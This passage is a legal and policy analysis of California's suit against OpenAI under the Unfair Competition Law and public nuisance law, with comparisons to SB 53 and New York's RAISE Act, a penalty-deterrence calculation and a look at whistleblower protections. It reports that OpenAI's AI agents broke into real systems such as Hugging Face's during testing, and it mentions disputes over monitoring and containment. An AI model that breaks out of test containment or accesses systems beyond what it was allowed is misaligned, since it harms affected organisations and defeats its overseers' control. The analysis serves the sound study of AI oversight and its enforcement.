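| What the state can seek | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Court-ordered changes, return of money, and here $2,500 per violation from each defendant | An order to end the nuisance |

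The difference in remedies may explain much of the state's choice. SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue a developer for a penalty, but it does not provide for an order requiring the developer to change how it tests its models. Bonta wants such an order, and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The claims about OpenAI's statements are also easier in some respects than they would have been under SB 53. Bonta could probably have used that act's ban on false or misleading statements to challenge OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and containment, because they concern how it manages the risk of autonomous cyberattacks. But the state would have had to show that the risk was catastrophic as the act defines it, and OpenAI could have relied on the good-faith exception. SB 53 also took effect only in January 2026, and the state describes warnings and assurances going back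 years.

The text of SB 53 weighs against one argument OpenAI might make, that California should not use a general law to punish a statement the act specifically exempts. The exception says only that "this subdivision" does not apply to such statements, and the act preserves remedies under other laws.

The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies resembles a claim that it breached SB 53's duty to follow its own framework. But under SB 53, the state would first have to show that the policy was part of OpenAI's frontier AI framework, a point that was already a problem in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the Unfair Competition Law, breaking a policy from any document can be evidence that OpenAI's assurances were misleading or its conduct unfair.

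The state might still use SB 53 in an Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law also covers breaches of other statutes. It could then argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 without seeking a penalty under SB 53 itself.

These laws also let the state avoid arguing over whether IM1 was Critical. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous", and he can try to prove this with test results, security alerts and staff messages. A formal designation would be useful evidence, but the claim does not require one. But the state cannot ask the court to enforce Critical safeguards just because a designation would have required them. It has to persuade a judge that the testing was unfair or a nuisance, and neither law sets a clear standard for how a company should contain an AI model.

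Public nuisance may be the harder claim. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the risk unsafe testing poses to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. OpenAI could answer that the agents entered only a limited number of systems, that it has since tightened its controls, and that companies learn which safeguards they need by testing dangerous abilities. The state would probably point to the other incidents as evidence that the danger continues.

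Both laws are also less useful before anything goes wrong. The investigation began after Hugging Face noticed the intruders and disclosed the breach. Unless an employee came forward, the Attorney General would have little reason to investigate a developer that kept an equally capable model inside the company, declined to designate it and had no visible accident.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that all its main competitors have also found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's Office. He pointed to the detailed technical report, the independent report, the notices to affected organisations and the stronger safeguards.

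Free Press Journal reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found signs that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. This may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it does not rebut the allegation that its assurances were misleading. The reports are better evidence of openness, although METR did not check OpenAI's account of how it detected the attack or whether its monitoring had been adequate.

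The state and OpenAI already disagree about how the company discovered its loss of control. The state writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware of it only after Hugging Face had informed it of the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its own security alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and that it then informed Hugging Face. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a customer, apparently without realising that its own agents were responsible. The logs and messages from those days should show who told whom, and whether anyone at OpenAI had suspected its agents earlier.

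No court had ruled on any of the allegations by 17 November, the day after Bonta filed the suit.

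## Whether the penalties make companies designate sooner or say less

A developer that puts off a designation saves money while it waits, but risks a penalty if the state finds out. An inequality can express this choice, in the style of the model of crime that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Delay pays when:

G > (p × N × F) + R

- G is the gain from postponing the safeguards, which includes earlier sales and the money and computing power that the safeguards would have used.
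- p is the chance of being caught, meaning that the state learns of the breach, sues and wins.
- N is the number of violations the court finds.
- F is the fine for each violation.
- R is the expected loss of reputation, which also depends on how likely customers, investors and staff are to find out.

This is a simplification, since executives also have non-financial reasons to designate a model. But it shows that the size of the fine makes no difference if a delay breaks no rule, because N is then zero.

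### The calculation with numbers

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is about $1 million every eight minutes.

However, a company's revenue is much larger than what it gains by delaying a designation. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. A company also keeps selling its existing models while a new one waits for safeguards, so it loses only the extra sales from the new model, minus the cost of serving those customers. Some of those customers would buy later anyway. If the safeguards are ready in time, as they were for Claude Opus 4, a designation need not delay the release.

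Suppose the developer in the invented example has Anthropic's revenue, and that building the High safeguards would have delayed the release by 82 days, from 10 April to 1 July. Suppose also that the new model adds 5% to revenue and that 10% of this remains after costs. Both percentages are made up. The developer then gains about $925,000 a day by releasing early, or $76 million in total.

The state might prove three violations: a misleading transparency report, a report that lacks required results, and a release that broke the framework. The maximum fine for all three is $3 million, so even if the state were certain to win, the developer would lose little more than three days of gain. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is $300,000, which the developer earns back in about eight hours.

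The developer also saves the cost of running the safeguards. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or $69 million a day. Monitoring that added 1% to these expenses would cost about $690,000 a day.

Reputation could matter far more than the fine. With a 10% chance of being caught, exposure would have to reduce the developer's profit by about $755 million before the $76 million gain stopped being worthwhile. That is the profit from six weeks of its total sales at the same margin. A company about to sell shares might well fear a loss that large, but no case yet shows how customers or investors react to a late designation. A designation can also be good publicity, because it shows customers that the model is powerful. For example, Sam Altman announced GPT-5.3-Codex's High level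 himself.

### How a court might count violations

SB 53 sets its maximum penalty "per violation" but has no rule for counting violations. In New York, the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for subsequent ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It is unclear whether a second breach proved in the same lawsuit counts as subsequent. The table counts such a breach as subsequent and treats New York's act as if it were already in force.

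| What counts as one violation | Number in the invented example | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each duty the developer broke | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each misleading statement, if the developer repeats its claim in four interviews | 5 | $5 million | $13 million |
| Each day from release to designation | 82 | $82 million | $244 million |

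The fine exceeds the $76 million gain only if each day counts as a separate violation. Even then, a 10% chance of being caught reduces the expected fine to about $8 million in California and $24 million in New York.

The Attorney General could make a reasonable case for counting breaches of the framework by the day, since a developer that sells a model without the required safeguards breaks the framework every day. A daily count is less natural for a misleading statement, which the developer makes once, even if it stays on a website for months. The developer could also argue that legislators can write a daily penalty when they want one. New York's act has a penalty of $1,000 a day, but only for a large developer that operates there without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. Over 82 days, that would come to $82,000.

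Unless courts count each day as a separate violation, the fine gives a developer little reason to end a delay that has already begun. Once the developer has published its misleading report on 10 April, it faces the same maximum fine whether it designates the model in May or in July. It might be better off never designating the model, because a late designation draws attention to the earlier report. A court might treat a prompt correction as a sign of good faith, but the act does not guarantee a lower penalty for one.

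California's suit against OpenAI seeks only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, IBTimes UK reports. With two named defendants, 200 violations would come to $1 million, but the total could be very large if a court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation.

The state also wants an order to give up profits, which would reduce G itself. In the invented example, a 10% chance of losing the $76 million gain would cost the developer about 25 times as much as the expected fine under SB 53, but the developer would still profit on average.

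### The larger fines that legislators dropped

Both states considered higher penalties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 1047, SB 53's vetoed predecessor, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for repeat offences. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum would have been at least about $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat offence. But these fines would have applied only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so a late designation alone might not have led to one. Cooley notes that New York's original act also had maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which the March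 2026 rewrite cut.

Business groups thought even $1 million was too much. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wrote that the bill would impose that penalty for "a possible paperwork error". They asked for a focus on material failures and at least 60 days to correct a violation without penalty. The worry about paperwork errors seems exaggerated, because the fine depends on severity and should be small for a clerical mistake. A correction period would have given developers who were late in making a designation a reason to come forward, but it would also have let them wait until someone caught them.

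Restoring the $10 million maximum would not change the result in the invented example. With three violations and a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $3 million, against a gain of $76 million. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $1 billion on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone.

### The argument that the ban backfires

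A developer can also reduce its risk of penalties by making fewer statements about catastrophic risk, because the state then has fewer to challenge. Online commentators raised this objection soon after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. One argued that a company's safest course is to avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, and that the problem gets worse when the company wants to say something that goes against prevailing opinion.

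The ban could discourage warnings as well as reassurance, because it covers any misleading statement about catastrophic risk, including an exaggerated one. If a company's tests so far are ambiguous and a researcher wants to write that the next model might help someone kill thousands of people, a cautious lawyer may suggest leaving the warning out.

Such a lawyer could cite GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was candid in the system card about the gaps in its framework, and within days the Midas Project accused it of breaking the law. A vaguer card would have given critics less to cite, although simply claiming to have followed the framework could have been riskier under the statement ban.

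The main reply is that a large developer cannot stay silent when it releases a model, because omitting required results from its transparency report is a separate violation with the same maximum fine. The good-faith exception also protects reasonable, honest mistakes. Another commentator argued that a penalty for bad-faith falsehoods does more good than harm if the law requires companies to give enough detail about catastrophic risk.

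Anthropic went further in its letter supporting the bill, arguing that without the law, labs could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because it already published such reports and the law would require its rivals to do the same. But the committee also saw a problem with voluntary reports, which varied so much in detail that they could give the false impression that some models were safer than others. A developer that tested thoroughly and published bad results could look worse than one that barely tested.

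These replies work best for the legal minimum. In AGORA's copy of the act, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices in their transparency reports. Much of the most useful material in current system cards is probably optional, including exact scores and OpenAI's warnings about the limits of its tests on Astra. The objection is strongest for interviews and blog posts, which the law doesn't require at all. The good-faith exception gives a company a defence in court, but one that wants to avoid court altogether may still prefer to say nothing.

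### What happened in 2026

There is no good evidence yet on which effect is stronger. No published study seems to have compared transparency reports from before and after SB 53 took effect to see whether they became shorter, vaguer or more precautionary.

Companies' conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence. The ban did not stop OpenAI from talking about Astra. In September, the company also published a framework for disclosing incidents in which AI agents misbehave, and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. But the Hugging Face attack had already given OpenAI a strong reason, apart from the law, to be more open. Reuters also reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

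OpenAI's framework for SB 53 is vaguer in places than its older one, and Zhu found that developers mostly weakened their existing commitments when they revised their frameworks. That is some evidence that companies are promising less, but frameworks are different documents from transparency reports. Precautionary designations are also weak evidence of the law's effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already making them in 2025, before it came into force.

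A proper study could count the numerical results, named tests and hedged conclusions in each developer's reports over several years, and compare developers the law covers with those it does not. The findings would still be hard to interpret, because models became much more capable in 2026, which gave developers more to report, and because a company preparing to sell shares has other reasons to choose its words carefully.

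### Who would find out

A postponed decision leaves few traces outside the company, so the chance of being caught depends heavily on employees reporting it. SB 53's special whistleblower protections apply only to a "covered employee", someone whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who ran the cyber test in the invented example would probably qualify, because harm from a catastrophic risk is one kind of critical safety incident. An engineer on another team who saw the score probably would not.

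Contractors are not covered, because the legislature removed them late in the bill's passage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this left out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. They are among the few people outside a company who might know about a bad result.

Employees without the special protections can still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The governor's expert group had pointed out that a company might break no existing law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. A large developer that fails to follow its framework now violates SB 53, so an employee who reports this should be protected under section 1102.5. Covered employees can also report a "specific and substantial danger"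 from catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule.

SB 53 also makes retaliation against covered employees easier to prove. For example, if an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can issue a temporary order while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins. But the act offers no financial reward for reporting. It protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but does not mention journalists.

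New York's original act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. The rewrite removed that section, according to Cooley, so workers there have to rely on general employment law.

If nobody comes forward, outsiders have to spot a missing designation from public documents. A group like the Midas Project can compare a system card with a framework, but it can't see the confidential summaries and incident reports that might contradict them. Whistleblower reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report on them, which should give some idea of how often employees come forward.

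The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53 either, because only the Attorney General can. New York's act also rules out private lawsuits. A company's chance of being caught therefore depends on whether one office in each state has the time and evidence to bring a case.

Evidence may be hard to get even after a public disaster. In its complaint against OpenAI, California describes the company's answers to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, The Vanguard USA reports. Bonta wrote that the full extent of the company's violations is unknown because of its lack of transparency, according to Broadband Breakfast. These allegations are unproven. The state at least knew that an attack had happened, whereas in the invented example it would have no reason to ask about a score of 64% unless someone told it the score existed.

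### David Robinson's account

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it was not taking the care he thought necessary. He criticised the company for relying on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge, and called for precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. He blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to extracts in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

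His account supports the idea that launch dates put pressure on safety work, and he knew the reports well. But the published extracts do not describe how OpenAI decides that a model has reached a threshold, or mention any designation it postponed or score it left out. A company can rush its launches and still designate a model on time. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

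The Attorney General would need more specific information to bring a case about a missing designation. An employee who knew of one could give the state the score, the names of the people who saw it and their reasons for waiting.
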